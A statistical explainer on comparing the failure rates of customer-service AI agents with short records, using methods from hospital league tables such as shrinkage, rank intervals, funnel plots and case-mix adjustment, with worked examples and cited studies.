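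The exchangeability assumption fails once we know of a relevant difference between the agents, such as that agent A can issue refunds and agent C can only answer questions. The usual remedy is to include that difference in the model, so that each agent only needs to be exchangeable with others like it in that respect.

The length of an agent's record may itself be related to its rate. Agents with short records may be worse than average because their operators have had little time to fix faults, or because operators withdraw agents that fail early. They may also be better, if newer agents use better models. A model with a single average assumes that neither is true. If that assumption is wrong, an agent's own record of 12 sessions contains too little data to correct much of the error in its estimate.

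Operators could also exploit a single average. An agent with 60 failures in 600 sessions would have an estimate of 8.9%. If its operator registered it again under a new name, the estimate would fall to 2%.

### Medicare's small hospitals

This problem led to a long dispute over Hospital Compare, a Medicare website that showed patients the death rates of individual hospitals. Medicare's model adjusted for how ill the patients were, then treated the hospitals' own effects as draws from one normal distribution. Its estimate for a hospital with few patients was therefore close to the national average.

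Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) checked the results of Medicare's model against Medicare claims for 208,157 heart-attack patients at 3,629 hospitals. The model significantly underestimated deaths at hospitals that treated few such patients, and adding the number of patients treated improved its predictions. This was consistent with earlier work by Ross, Normand and colleagues (2010), *Hospital Volume and 30-Day Mortality for Three Common Medical Conditions*, which found lower mortality at busier hospitals for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. One co-author of that paper, Harlan Krumholz, had led the paper that proposed Medicare's model.

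George and colleagues asked whether the average ratings for small hospitals were "a discovery or an assumption" and concluded that they were a mistake. Three patients are too few to check the prediction for one hospital, but researchers can add up the predictions for hundreds of such hospitals and compare the total with the actual number of deaths.

They fitted several models to two years of heart-attack data and tested them on the following six months. The test compared 1,302 patients at the lowest-volume fifth of hospitals, each of which had treated at most 23 Medicare heart-attack patients in three years, with 6,510 similar patients at the highest-volume fifth.

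| | Deaths at low-volume hospitals | Deaths among similar patients at high-volume hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 28.3% | 19.8% |
| Predicted by Medicare's model | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| Predicted with volume added | 28.4% | 20.7% |

Medicare's model predicted a gap of 1.5 percentage points, but the actual gap was 8.5. The model with volume, which shrinks each hospital's estimate towards the average for hospitals of similar volume, predicted 7.7. The matching covered only recorded characteristics, so some of the gap may reflect differences between patients that Medicare's data missed. That makes it less certain that small hospitals cause more deaths, but both models used the same data, and the model with volume predicted the deaths much more accurately.

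### The case for a single average

The raw death rates of tiny hospitals can be very wrong, though some of Medicare's critics opposed any shrinkage. Ash and colleagues point out that a hospital with two heart-attack patients can only have an observed death rate of 0%, 50% or 100%, while hardly any hospital's true rate lies outside 5% to 25%. Medicare could leave such hospitals out, publish the raw figures with a warning, or shrink them towards a target value. The committee favoured shrinkage and made it a top priority to evaluate targets that depend on a hospital's features. But it declined to endorse volume as one of those features, for three reasons.

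Some small hospitals are excellent, and it would be unfair to mark them down because other small hospitals do badly. Low volume may also result from poor quality, if patients and doctors have learned to avoid a hospital. And small hospitals may have sicker patients in ways the data don't record, in which case their higher death rates are partly due to inadequate adjustment. The committee preferred features such as the number of beds, which doesn't respond to recent results, and thought that volume from earlier years was probably safe to use. It also insisted that such features affect only the estimate of a hospital's own rate, and that the standard for comparison depend on the patients alone. Otherwise a bad rural hospital could look acceptable next to other bad rural hospitals.

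The link between size and quality also varies. *Do small hospitals have lower quality?*, a study of English hospitals, found that hospitals with over 550 beds had heart-attack death rates 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points lower than those with under 400. Size made no significant difference for hip fractures and strokes, and overall death rates after emergency admission were slightly higher at the largest hospitals.

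A single average also protects hospitals from false accusations. *Quality of Quality Measurement* (Glance, Li and Dick, 2016) simulated hospitals of known quality to see which ones each method would flag. *Nonhierarchical vs hierarchical modeling to measure hospital performance* (Mathias, 2016) reports that, at low volumes, the hierarchical models missed 90.6% of the bad hospitals and the ordinary ones missed 65.3%. But 38.9% of the hospitals that the ordinary models flagged were average, compared with 5.3% for the hierarchical models. These figures support using a single average if flagged hospitals will be fined, but count against it if they will be inspected.

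Glance, Thirukumaran and colleagues (2020), in *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings*, partly defended Medicare's practice. They rated 1,166 hospitals from one to five stars on deaths after heart-valve replacement, with and without case volume in the model. The rating changed for 29% of hospitals with fewer than 25 cases, compared with 8.5% to 11.3% of larger hospitals. Of the 93 small hospitals that had three stars under the standard method, 56 dropped to one or two. Medicare does not publish results for hospitals with fewer than 25 cases, so Glance and colleagues concluded that the published ratings were not distorted.

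Their own figures suggest the cutoff only partly solves the problem. Hospitals with 25 to 49 cases had 37% more deaths than expected for their patients, while the standard model estimated that the typical hospital in this group had 2% fewer. The star ratings mostly agreed, but the model's estimated death rates were still too low. A patient choosing between two hospitals would want the more accurate rate.

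The dispute suggests a test that any agent registry could run by adding up the predicted failures for all the agents with short records and comparing the total with the actual number. A and B alone have too few sessions for this. Together they had one failure in 22 sessions, and a 2% rate would produce at least one failure 36% of the time. With 300 such agents, a registry would have about 3,300 sessions and expect 66 failures, enough to notice if the true rate was twice as high. If agents with short records actually averaged 4%, A's estimate would rise to 3.6% and A would fall behind E.

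A buyer should want that correction because it gives a better prediction. A regulator deciding on a penalty has more reason to hesitate, since agent A would be marked down for other agents' failures. The committee's warning about volume applies here too, because an agent may have a short record because customers found it unsafe and stopped using it. Features fixed before release, such as an agent's permissions and how thoroughly its operator tested it, avoid that problem.

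### Choosing a prior when little is known

When there are no comparable agents from which to estimate a prior, a common fallback is the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The estimate becomes (k + 1)/(n + 2), which gives A 7.1%, four times its estimate under Beta(2, 98). The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), another standard choice when there is little prior knowledge, gives A 3.8%. E's estimate is 2.0% under all three priors.

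The uniform prior implies that half of all agents fail in more than half of their sessions, so it is less neutral than it sounds. This is a strange assumption about customer-service agents that companies have chosen to release, though it may be reasonable for scores on a hard test, which can fall anywhere on the scale. With 12 clean sessions, the choice of prior largely determines the estimate.

Conservative Bayesian inference does not require a complete prior. Zhao and colleagues developed a version for driverless cars in which the assessor states only a few beliefs, such as 90% confidence that a car meets its design target. Many priors fit these beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the car after testing.

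Suppose that an assessor is confident to degree θ that an agent's failure rate is at or below a target t, and wants to know whether the rate is below a looser limit L. After n clean sessions, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at t, because better agents would have been even more likely to produce a clean record. It puts the rest just above L, where an unacceptable agent is most likely to pass unnoticed. The resulting confidence that the rate is within the limit is

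θ(1 − t)^n / [θ(1 − t)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − L)^n]

If the target is 1%, the limit is 5% and the assessor starts out 80% confident that A is within the limit, A's 12 clean sessions raise that confidence to 87%. Reaching 95% would take 38 clean sessions in total, or 72 if the assessor had started at 50%. The classical calculation, which uses no prior knowledge, requires 59.

For cars the numbers are far larger. Zhao and colleagues took the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as the limit and a rate 100 times lower as the target. With the classical method, a car needs 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers. With conservative inference, it needs 69 million if the assessor was already 90% confident that it met the target, and 476 million if only 10% confident. That prior confidence has to come from evidence, and Zhao and colleagues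 suggest looking at how many similar systems, checked in the same way, turned out to meet their targets. Other agents' records could be used in the same way to set the prior confidence for A.

The method requires much more testing once a failure occurs. For a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, one death raises the requirement to 3.9 billion miles even with 90% prior confidence, compared with 243 million by the classical method. No amount of failure-free testing can show that a rate is below the target, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below it. Zhao and colleagues also warn that a prior that is pessimistic about whether a car meets a limit can be too optimistic about its expected failure rate, so an assessor cannot use one cautious prior for every question.

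They also extended the method to new versions, which can help decide how much of an agent's old record should count after an update. Suppose the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to show with 90% confidence that it meets the limit. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million miles of its own, and if 80% sure, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the 90% confidence applied only to the old version. An operator who wants old sessions to count therefore needs evidence about the effect of the update, for example from running the same tests on both versions.

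## Ranks and funnel plots: comparing many agents at once

Sorting the five agents' shrinkage estimates gives the order D, C, A, E, B. D and C are one place apart, as are E and B, even though the first pair differs by only 0.03 percentage points and the second by 0.7. Anyone using the list also needs to know how likely each rank is to be right.

### Why sorting estimates can give poor ranks

An agent's true rank is the number of agents, including itself, whose failure rates are no higher than its own. Rank 1 is therefore the safest. Lin, Louis and colleagues (2006), in *Loss Function Based Ranking in Two-Stage, Hierarchical Models*, use a formula that Laird and Louis introduced in 1989:

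R(k) = Σ I(p_k ≥ p_j), summed over all agents j

Here I equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A rank changes only when one agent's rate crosses another's, so a small error in a rate may move an agent several places or none. Ranking agents by the best estimates of their rates therefore doesn't always give the best estimates of their ranks.

Sorting agents by observed share tends to put short records at both ends, as it did with A and B, while sorting by statistical significance tends to put long records there. In a test against a 1% standard, E would come last because the evidence against it is by far the strongest, even though B's estimated rate is higher.

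Sorting shrunken estimates usually works much better than sorting raw ones. Lin and colleagues simulated 200 units, some with 100 times as much chance variance as others. Sorting the raw estimates gave a squared error in the ranks 23% above the lowest achievable, while sorting the shrunken ones gave an error less than 1% above it. But the result depended on the scale, because the excess error rose to 5% when they sorted the averages of an exponential transformation of the same quantities, even though the transformation doesn't change the true order.

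Comparing the five agents by their averages can mislead. D has a lower estimate than C, but C has a 52% chance of being the safer of the two. C's distribution has a long upper tail, which raises its average but has little effect on the probability that it is safer than D.

### Ranking every draw

A computer can estimate the ranks directly from the posterior distributions:

1. Draw one possible failure rate for each agent from its posterior.
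2. Rank the five draws.
3. Repeat this many thousands of times and record every agent's rank each time.

One set of draws might be 2.9% for A, 1.9% for B, 1.1% for C, 1.6% for D and 2.0% for E, which would put C first and A last. An agent's expected rank is its average rank over many repetitions, and its rank interval is the range that covers the middle 95% of those ranks. Its probability of being the least safe is the share of repetitions in which it comes last.

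| Agent | Expected rank | 95% rank interval | Chance of being safest | Chance of being least safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2.47 | 1 to 5 | 21% | 5% |
| C | 2.50 | 1 to 5 | 31% | 11% |
| A | 2.66 | 1 to 5 | 36% | 19% |
| E | 3.56 | 2 to 5 | 1% | 15% |
| B | 3.81 | 1 to 5 | 11% | 50% |

An agent's expected rank is also one plus the sum of the probabilities that each other agent is safer. For D, that is 1 + 0.51 + 0.25 + 0.52 + 0.19 = 2.47.

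Four of the five intervals cover every possible rank, and the fifth, E's, excludes only first place. E's failure rate is known to within about 0.4 points either way, but its rank also depends on the rates of the other four, which are much less certain. Collecting another 6,000 sessions from E would barely narrow its rank interval.

Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996), in *League Tables and Their Limitations*, used this kind of simulation to challenge government rankings of schools and hospitals. They studied 17 of the heart surgeons whose patient death rates New York State had published by name. They could confidently place only five in the upper or lower half when they treated each surgeon's record separately, and only two when they used a hierarchical model. For 15 Scottish health boards ranked by teenage conception rates, the hierarchical model also made the estimated rates more accurate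 but the ranks more uncertain. Shrinkage moves the estimates closer together, so more of the possible orders remain plausible.

Ranks this uncertain also change a lot from year to year. In New York, 46% of surgeons moved from one half of the list to the other in a single year, and two researchers took this as a sign that the state's adjustment for patients' illness was inaccurate. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter thought it was inevitable when ranking people who perform about equally well. Agent B, for example, has a 77% chance of breaking no rules in its next ten sessions. If a registry ranked agents only on each period's observed share, B would probably rise from last place to a tie for first without having improved.

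### Different decisions, different orders

Lin and colleagues show that the best ranking depends on which mistakes matter. Expected ranks minimise the average squared error across the whole list, so they suit a registry that ranks every agent. Sorting agents by their probability of being in the worst tenth is better for finding that group.

If customer-service agents' failure rates follow the Beta(2, 98) distribution, the safest tenth have rates below 0.54% and the least safe tenth have rates above 3.9%. The posteriors then give:

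| Agent | Expected failures in 10,000 sessions | Chance of being in the safest tenth | Chance of being in the least safe tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 157 | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| C | 160 | 5% | 1% |
| A | 179 | 12% | 7% |
| E | 200 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| B | 273 | 2% | 20% |

A buyer who wants the fewest failures should choose D, although C would be almost as good. Someone looking for an exceptionally safe agent should test A further. A regulator looking for the least safe tenth should start with B, then look at A, and can leave E until last, even though E ranks fourth on its estimated rate. A's probabilities of being in the safest tenth and the least safe tenth are both close to the 10% that an agent with no record would have, so they mostly reflect how little anyone knows about A. Even B has only about a 20% chance of being in the least safe tenth.

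The choice of method matters less when the data are poor. Lin and colleagues ranked 3,173 American kidney dialysis centres by how their patient deaths compared with the number expected. Of the 635 centres most likely to be in the worst fifth, expected ranks would have missed 39. But the two methods' error rates were 64% and 65% of the rate with no data. Some centres in the highest-mortality tenth of the ranking had only a 45% probability of truly being in the worst fifth, which rose to 57% with four years of data instead of one.

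### Rankability

Rankability is the measurement reliability of a whole league table, meaning the share of the variation in observed rates that reflects real differences between the units. Researchers have calculated it for Dutch hospitals, among others:

rankability = τ²/(τ² + s²)

τ² is the variance of the true rates, and s² is the variance due to chance in a typical unit's observed rate, usually taken as the median across units. The order is pure chance at 0% and exactly right at 100%.

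For agents whose rates follow the Beta(2, 98) distribution and who have n sessions each, rankability is n/(n + 100), which is also the weight shrinkage gives an agent's own record. It is 11% with 12 sessions, 50% with 100 and 75% with 300. The median record among the five agents is C's, with 150 sessions, so the table's rankability is 60%. That single figure doesn't show how much less informative A's and B's records are than E's. A registry with many short records should therefore calculate rankability separately for agents with short and long records.

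A rankability of 50% or even 75% still leaves considerable doubt about which units are best. *Invidious Comparisons* (Gu and Koenker, 2020) considers picking the top tenth when the measurement error is about as large as the real variation, a rankability of 50%. If true quality follows a normal distribution, a selected unit may have no better than about even odds of belonging in the top tenth, even if the person selecting knows that distribution exactly. In a simulation by Lin and colleagues with a rankability of 75%, a unit estimated to be exactly at the 80th percentile had only a 42% chance of truly being above it. A unit needed an estimated percentile above 97 to have a 95% chance of belonging in the top fifth.

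Gu and Koenker also studied 3,230 dialysis centres with consistent records. They estimated that, even with their best method, 52% of the centres selected as the worst 4% would not belong in that group. Ranking on unadjusted estimates raised this share only to 54%. The official ratings give the top grade to 711 centres (22%), but Gu and Koenker could award only 230 top grades if they kept the expected share of undeserved ones to 20%. When they regraded the centres for each three-year period, about 44% of those with the top grade and 33% of those with the bottom grade received the same grade in the next period.

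### Confidence sets for ranks

The rank intervals above depend on the prior. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that does not need one. The method compares each unit with every other unit and counts the differences too large to attribute to chance.

They illustrate it with five areas of the United States ranked by how well children from poor families do as adults. Trenton ranked third. It did significantly worse than one area, significantly better than another, and not significantly differently from the other two, so its true rank could be anywhere from second to fourth. The intervals for the four differences must all be correct at once with 95% probability, so each has to be wider than an ordinary 95% interval.

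None of the ten pairs among agents A to E differs significantly in an exact test, even without this widening, so each agent's confidence set runs from first to fifth. The normal approximation is again unsuitable, because it would make A appear significantly safer than E. Resampling A's record has the same problem, since every sample from 12 clean sessions is clean. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) constructs confidence sets for ranks that remain valid in small samples, for counts such as votes for political parties. The R package *csranks* (2024) implements methods from this line of work.

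Comparing the usual 95% intervals by eye is unreliable, because two agents' intervals can overlap even when the difference between the agents is significant. Goldstein (2014) notes in *Using League Table Rankings in Public Policy Formation* that intervals used to compare two chosen schools by overlap should be about 0.7 times the usual length.

The strict method can produce intervals too wide to be informative. In their *Reply* to comments on their paper, Gu and Koenker (2023) applied it to noisy estimates for 100 large American counties, and every county's interval ran from 1 to 100. Their own method limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of selections that are wrong. It chose two counties for the top ten with a limit of 5%, and four with a limit of 30%. It favoured precise estimates. Bucks and Macomb counties had almost identical scores, but only Macomb, whose score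 was more precise, was ever selected.

In their *Comment on "Invidious Comparisons"* (2022), Mogstad and colleagues defended the stricter standard for decisions such as dismissing teachers. It allows an official to say that, with high probability, no teacher was wrongly dismissed. A 5% false discovery rate does not support that claim because it is only an average, and it allows up to a 10% chance that more than half of the dismissals are wrong. Gu and Koenker accepted that the stricter standard may be preferable when the stakes are this high, although it misses more of the units that deserve selection. A regulator deciding whether to ban agents has good reason to accept those misses, but an inspector choosing which logs to read does not.

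### Building a funnel plot

A funnel plot shows many agents without ranking them. Each point is an agent, plotted by its exposure on the horizontal axis and its observed rate on the vertical axis. A horizontal line marks the expected rate, and two curves around it show how far an agent's observed rate could differ from it by chance if its true rate were the expected one. The curves are far apart where records are short and close together where they are long, which gives the plot its funnel shape. David Spiegelhalter described the method for comparing institutions in a 2005 paper.

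With a centre line at 2%, the approximate 95% limits for n sessions are

2% ± 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98/n)

At 600 sessions, the standard error is 0.57 points, so the limits are 0.9% and 3.1%.

| Agent | Sessions | Observed share | Approximate 95% limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10 | 10% | 0% to 10.7% |
| A | 12 | 0% | 0% to 9.9% |
| C | 150 | 1.3% | 0% to 4.2% |
| D | 600 | 1.5% | 0.9% to 3.1% |
| E | 6,000 | 2.0% | 1.6% to 2.4% |

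No agent is outside its limits. B's 10% failure rate is unremarkable, because an agent with a 2% failure rate would fail at least once in ten sessions 18% of the time. Two failures would have been notable, since the chance of two or more is only 1.6%.

Limits calculated from the binomial formula itself are safer for records this short. If the centre line were a 1% standard, the approximate upper limit for ten sessions would be 7.2% and B would be outside it. But an agent with a 1% failure rate has nearly a 10% chance of at least one failure in ten sessions, so B should not be flagged.

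Wide limits can also hide a dangerous agent. If B broke a rule in 10% of its sessions, it would have only a 26% chance of two or more failures in its first ten. Narrower limits would not solve this, because they would flag every agent with a single failure in its first ten sessions, including 18% of those with a 2% failure rate. A regulator can reduce the risk only by collecting more data or by restricting what an agent may do until its record is longer. Shading the region where records are too short to reveal even a 10% failure rate would at least stop readers from taking a place inside the funnel as a sign of safety.

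### Many agents and repeated checks

The more agents a regulator checks, the more will fall outside the limits by chance. Among 1,000 agents that all have long records and failure rates of exactly 2%, about 25 would be above the upper 95% limit. Funnel plots often include a second pair of limits at 99.8%, and only about one of the 1,000 would be above the upper limit of that pair.

The wider limits also miss more unsafe agents. At 600 sessions, the 99.8% upper limit is 3.8%. An agent with a true failure rate of 4% would exceed the 95% limit about 87% of the time, but the 99.8% limit only about 62%. Controlling the false discovery rate is a compromise between the two. If a regulator sets that rate at 10% and flags 40 agents, about four of them should be false alarms on average.

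Repeated checks of the same agent cause a similar problem. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 2% has a 5% chance of being outside the 95% limits at any one check. If a regulator checks the agent's cumulative record every 600 sessions, the agent has about a 19% chance of being outside the limits at least once in ten checks. The regulator could use limits designed for continuous monitoring, or decide in advance when to check and use wider limits each time.

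### When agents vary more than chance allows

The limits assume that every agent has the same true rate and that sessions are independent. Real agents will rarely meet both conditions, so their observed rates will vary more than chance alone would produce (overdispersion), and more agents than expected will fall outside the limits.

To measure it, an analyst divides each agent's distance from the centre line by its standard error, squares the result, and averages the squares over all agents. This average, φ, should be about 1 if the observed shares vary only by chance. In the invented registry of 200 agents used earlier to estimate a prior, chance accounted for about half of the variance in observed shares, so φ is about 2.

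Analysts use two main corrections. The multiplicative one widens all the limits by √φ, which here is about 1.4. The additive one treats the agents' true rates as varying around the centre line with variance τ², and adds this to the chance variance:

2% ± 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98/n + τ²)

CRAN's *Funnel Plots for Indirectly-standardised ratios*, a guide to software for making these charts, traces such methods to meta-analysis, which combines clinical trials of different sizes. For the registry, τ² is 0.000194, and the two corrections give very different upper limits for long records.

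| Sessions | Chance alone | Multiplicative correction | Additive correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 600 | 3.1% | 3.6% | 5.0% |
| 6,000 | 2.4% | 2.5% | 4.8% |

With the additive correction, the funnel's limits stop narrowing and become almost parallel. REF's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, a case study from the UK's assessment of university research, links this to the unavoidable imperfection of adjusting for patients' risk. Even a very large record cannot show that a hospital is unusual if its patients differ from other hospitals' in ways nobody measured.

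England's health service publishes a mortality indicator for its hospital trusts. Significance, a statistics magazine, reported that two ways of setting the indicator's limits produced considerably different numbers of outliers.

One objection to additive limits is that they treat real differences in safety as acceptable variation. An agent with 240 failures in 6,000 sessions has a failure rate of 4%, twice the average, and chance could not plausibly explain the difference. Yet it would still be inside the additive limit of 4.8%. The more agents differ in safety, the larger τ² becomes, and the higher an agent's failure rate must be to fall outside the limits. If half the agents in a registry were dangerous, the funnel could widen enough to include every dangerous agent.

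Whether the objection succeeds depends on where the extra variation comes from. If agents differ mainly because some have more difficult customers or operators who detect more failures, narrow limits would flag agents because of their circumstances. If they differ mainly in how safe they are, the correction hides the differences the regulator wants to find. The regulator cannot distinguish these explanations using the observed shares alone, so it has to check the agents' tasks and how operators detect failures.

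Until then, a flag from the narrow limits is a reason to investigate, and the wide limits show which agents are unusual even allowing for the variation among agents. Neither shows whether an agent is acceptable. The regulator needs a fixed standard for that, one that does not loosen as agents become more varied.

### Choosing agents or charting them

Supporters of control charts, such as funnel plots, think that ranks invite people to explain differences that are only due to chance. Spiegelhalter's letter *Funnel plots for institutional comparison* discussed a proposal by Mohammed and colleagues to use control charts to avoid spurious league tables. He criticised their version for plotting the number of events on a square-root scale, which he found unintuitive and which obscured the actual rates.

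A chart suits an inspector, who can leave the agents inside the limits unranked and look into the others. It also fits the "risk-based" approach described in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2011), in which regulators concentrate inspections where problems seem most likely. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter would even accept rankings for this purpose, as "screening instruments, but not as definitive judgments on individual institutions".

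But a buyer has to choose an agent, and a chart with all five inside the limits doesn't help with that choice. Gu and Koenker cite a relevant 1950 result by the statistician Raghu Raj Bahadur. When all the options are measured equally precisely, it is best to choose the one with the best average, even if its lead is not significant. Spreading the choice over several options whenever a test finds no difference between them does worse.

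Economists have had a similar argument about an experiment that helped poor families in the Seattle area move to the third of neighbourhoods with the highest estimated prospects for children. Mogstad and colleagues could not statistically distinguish these neighbourhoods from the others, so nobody could be confident that the families had moved somewhere better.

Petrou-Zeniou (2026), in *Uncertainty in Compound Decisions*, asked instead which neighbourhoods someone would choose if they knew the overall distribution of neighbourhoods but had only a noisy estimate for each one. Petrou-Zeniou could be confident that this person would include 9% of the neighbourhoods and exclude 44%. Even at the lower confidence limit, the expected gap between neighbourhoods classed as high and low was about five percentile points of adult earnings. The two findings are compatible because a choice can be good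 on average even when nobody can prove the rank of any single neighbourhood.

The same is true of the five agents. Choosing D over B should prevent about 116 failures in 10,000 sessions, although both agents' rank intervals run from first to fifth. Choosing D over C should prevent about three, so a small difference in price or features would justify choosing C. The buyer can see this from the expected failure rates, but not from the ranks or the funnel plot.

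Goldstein adds that parents choosing a school need to know how good it will be several years later, and this extra uncertainty makes it very hard to tell schools apart. A company signing a long contract for an agent has the same difficulty if the developer can replace the underlying model during the contract.

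## Adjusting for case mix, and where adjustment failed

Rank intervals and funnel plots account for chance but not for differences in risk between sessions, which can make comparisons misleading. Two more invented agents, X and Y, have each handled 1,000 customer-service tasks. X mostly answers low-risk questions about orders, while Y mostly settles high-risk refund disputes.

| Agent | Low-risk tasks | Failures | High-risk tasks | Failures | Crude failure rate |
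|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 900 | 9 (1%) | 100 | 12 (12%) | 2.1% |
| Y | 100 | 1 (1%) | 900 | 72 (8%) | 7.3% |

X's crude failure rate is less than a third of Y's, but only because nine-tenths of X's tasks are low-risk. The two agents do equally well on low-risk tasks, and Y does better on high-risk ones.

Whether a run fails can depend much more on the task than on the agent. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) analysed a benchmark in which 17 models attempted 134 tasks. The benchmark's designers had sorted the tasks into three difficulty levels, and the share of runs that failed was 31% at the easiest level, 71% at the middle level and 96% at the hardest. Comparing a failed run with a successful one, a predictor given only each task's difficulty and subject area rated the failed run riskier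 83% of the time, counting ties as half. A predictor given only the model did so 57% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Most of these failures were unfinished work rather than broken rules, so the gap may be different for safety.

### Indirect and direct standardisation

Indirect standardisation compares an agent's failures with the number that an average agent would have had on the same tasks. Across both agents, 1% of low-risk tasks and 8.4% of high-risk tasks ended in failure. The expected numbers are therefore

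X: 900 × 1% + 100 × 8.4% = 17.4

Y: 100 × 1% + 900 × 8.4% = 76.6

X had 21 failures, which is 1.21 times the expected number, and Y had 73, which is 0.95 times. Y now ranks ahead of X. The same calculation for hospital deaths gives the standardised mortality ratio, which statisticians usually multiply by 100.

The evidence against X is weak, though, because an average agent would have 21 or more failures on X's tasks about 22% of the time. Y's ratio is also less informative than it looks, because Y handled 90% of the high-risk tasks and is mostly being compared with itself. In a registry of hundreds of agents, no single agent would have so much influence on the reference rates.

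Direct standardisation applies each agent's own failure rates to one common mix of tasks. With equal numbers of low-risk and high-risk tasks, X would fail in 6.5% of all tasks and Y in 4.5%. A buyer can use its own mix of tasks instead. If one task in ten were high-risk, the figures would be 2.1% for X and 1.7% for Y.

The direct method needs a reasonable record from every agent on every type of task. X's 6.5% depends mostly on its 100 high-risk tasks, where the exact 95% interval for its failure rate is 6.4% to 20.0%. With 30 types of task instead of two, many agents would have no record for some types. The indirect method needs only an agent's total failures and its mix of tasks, so it works better with short records.

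But two indirectly standardised ratios are not strictly comparable, because each is weighted by that agent's own mix of tasks. Suppose that agents V and W both fail in 2% of low-risk tasks and 8% of high-risk ones, but V has X's mix of tasks and W has Y's. Under the same reference rates, V has 26 failures against 17.4 expected, a ratio of 1.49. W has 74 against 76.6 expected, a ratio of 0.97. V looks about 50% worse than W, although a buyer would get the same number of failures from either on the same tasks. The ratios differ because both agents are worse than average on low-risk tasks, and V does far more of those. The problem disappears only if each agent is better or worse than average by the same factor on every type of task.

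Mohammed, Manktelow and Hofer (2012) distinguish the question of how an average patient would fare at each hospital from the question of how each hospital's patients would fare at an average hospital. They compared four versions of the mortality ratio, found significant differences between them, and saw no obvious choice between the two questions. For agents, the choice depends on the decision being made. A regulator who wants to know whether an agent does worse than it should on its own work can use the indirect ratio. A buyer comparing several agents for the same job needs to compare them on the same case mix.

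### Adjusting for many risk factors at once

Tasks differ in more than one way, and a table with a cell for every combination of risk factors would be mostly empty. Analysts therefore use logistic regression:

logit(p) = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that a task ends in failure, and each x is a risk factor, such as the amount of money at stake. The analyst fits the model to all agents' tasks, calculates p for each task, and adds up each agent's probabilities to get its expected number of failures. Medicare used this method when it first published hospital death rates in 1986.

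*Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling* (Normand and Shahian, 2007) gives an example from 13 Massachusetts hospitals that performed 4,603 heart bypass operations in 2002. Two of the hospitals had 15 deaths each.

| Hospital | Operations | Observed death rate | Expected death rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 381 | 3.94% | 2.94% | 1.34 |
| 13 | 419 | 3.58% | 1.91% | 1.87 |

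Hospital 3 had the highest death rate in the state, but it also had the riskiest patients. After adjustment for patient risk, hospital 13 looks worst. The adjustment is uncertain because only 101 patients died. A heart attack in the six hours before surgery multiplied the odds of death by an estimated 9.9, with a 95% interval from 2.4 to 26.6. The interval is wide because fewer than 1% of the patients had a heart attack in those six hours.

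An analyst can put the same risk factors into a hierarchical model, where each agent also has its own effect. This matters when the least safe agents do the riskiest work. Without the agent effects, the regression would attribute some of those agents' failures to the tasks, and their expected counts would be too high. The hierarchical model estimates the effects of the risk factors and the agents together, then calculates expected failures as if an average agent had done the tasks. It also shrinks each agent's adjusted result towards the average, so X's 1.21 would move closer to 1.

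### What adjustment cannot fix

Adjustment can only account for recorded risks. Suppose half of X's refund disputes involve abusive customers, compared with one in six of Y's, and nobody records which ones. Both agents fail in 18% of the abusive disputes and 6% of the others. X then has 9 failures in 50 abusive disputes and 3 in 50 ordinary ones, for a total of 12. Y has 27 in 150 and 45 in 750, for a total of 72. These are the figures in the first table, even though the agents are equally safe.

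Statisticians call the confounding that remains after adjustment residual confounding. *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance* (Lilford and Pronovost, 2010) calls it the "case-mix adjustment fallacy" to attribute whatever difference remains after adjustment to the quality of care.

Adjustment also fails when agents' tasks do not overlap. If X handled only low-risk tasks and Y only high-risk ones, the pooled rate for each risk level would come from a single agent, and both agents would have a ratio of exactly 1. A regression can still give them different figures, but only by assuming that risk factors work the same way in tasks that one of the agents has never done. Medicare's 1986 release included a hospice where 87.6% of patients had died and the model predicted 22.5% (Smith, Mossialos and colleagues, *Performance Measurement for Health System Improvement*).

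A third mistake is to adjust for something the agent caused. Normand and Shahian give the example of pneumonia, which predicts death after surgery but may result from bad surgical care. If it does, treating it as a risk factor gives the hospital credit for its own complication. Adjusting for session length could cause the same problem with agents, since an agent that misunderstands customers will have longer sessions. Normand and Shahian also warn that adjusting for patients' race could hide the failings of a hospital without translators. For the same reason, adjusting for a customer's language would hide the failings of an agent that serves some languages badly.

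An agent can also change its own case mix by declining hard tasks or passing them to a person, much as some surgeons reportedly turned away risky patients. Suppose an agent no safer than X or Y escalates every abusive dispute. It fails in 6% of the disputes it keeps, while the reference rate for disputes is 8.4%, so it appears 29% safer than average on disputes. Escalating may well be right, but the agent hasn't handled any dispute better than the others would. Operators can reduce this problem by classifying tasks before the agent acts and keeping the escalated ones in the record.

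### The Mid Staffordshire dispute

The best-documented argument about whether adjustment works concerns death rates at English hospitals. In 2001 the company Dr Foster Intelligence began publishing annual standardised mortality ratios for these hospitals, using a method from researchers at Imperial College London. The method adjusts for age, sex, local deprivation, diagnosis, emergency admission, earlier emergency admissions, palliative care and the Charlson index, a score for a patient's other illnesses. Mid Staffordshire's ratio for the year to March 2006 was 127, or 27% more deaths than expected. Mortality alerts led the regulator, the Healthcare Commission, to investigate, and it found very poor care.

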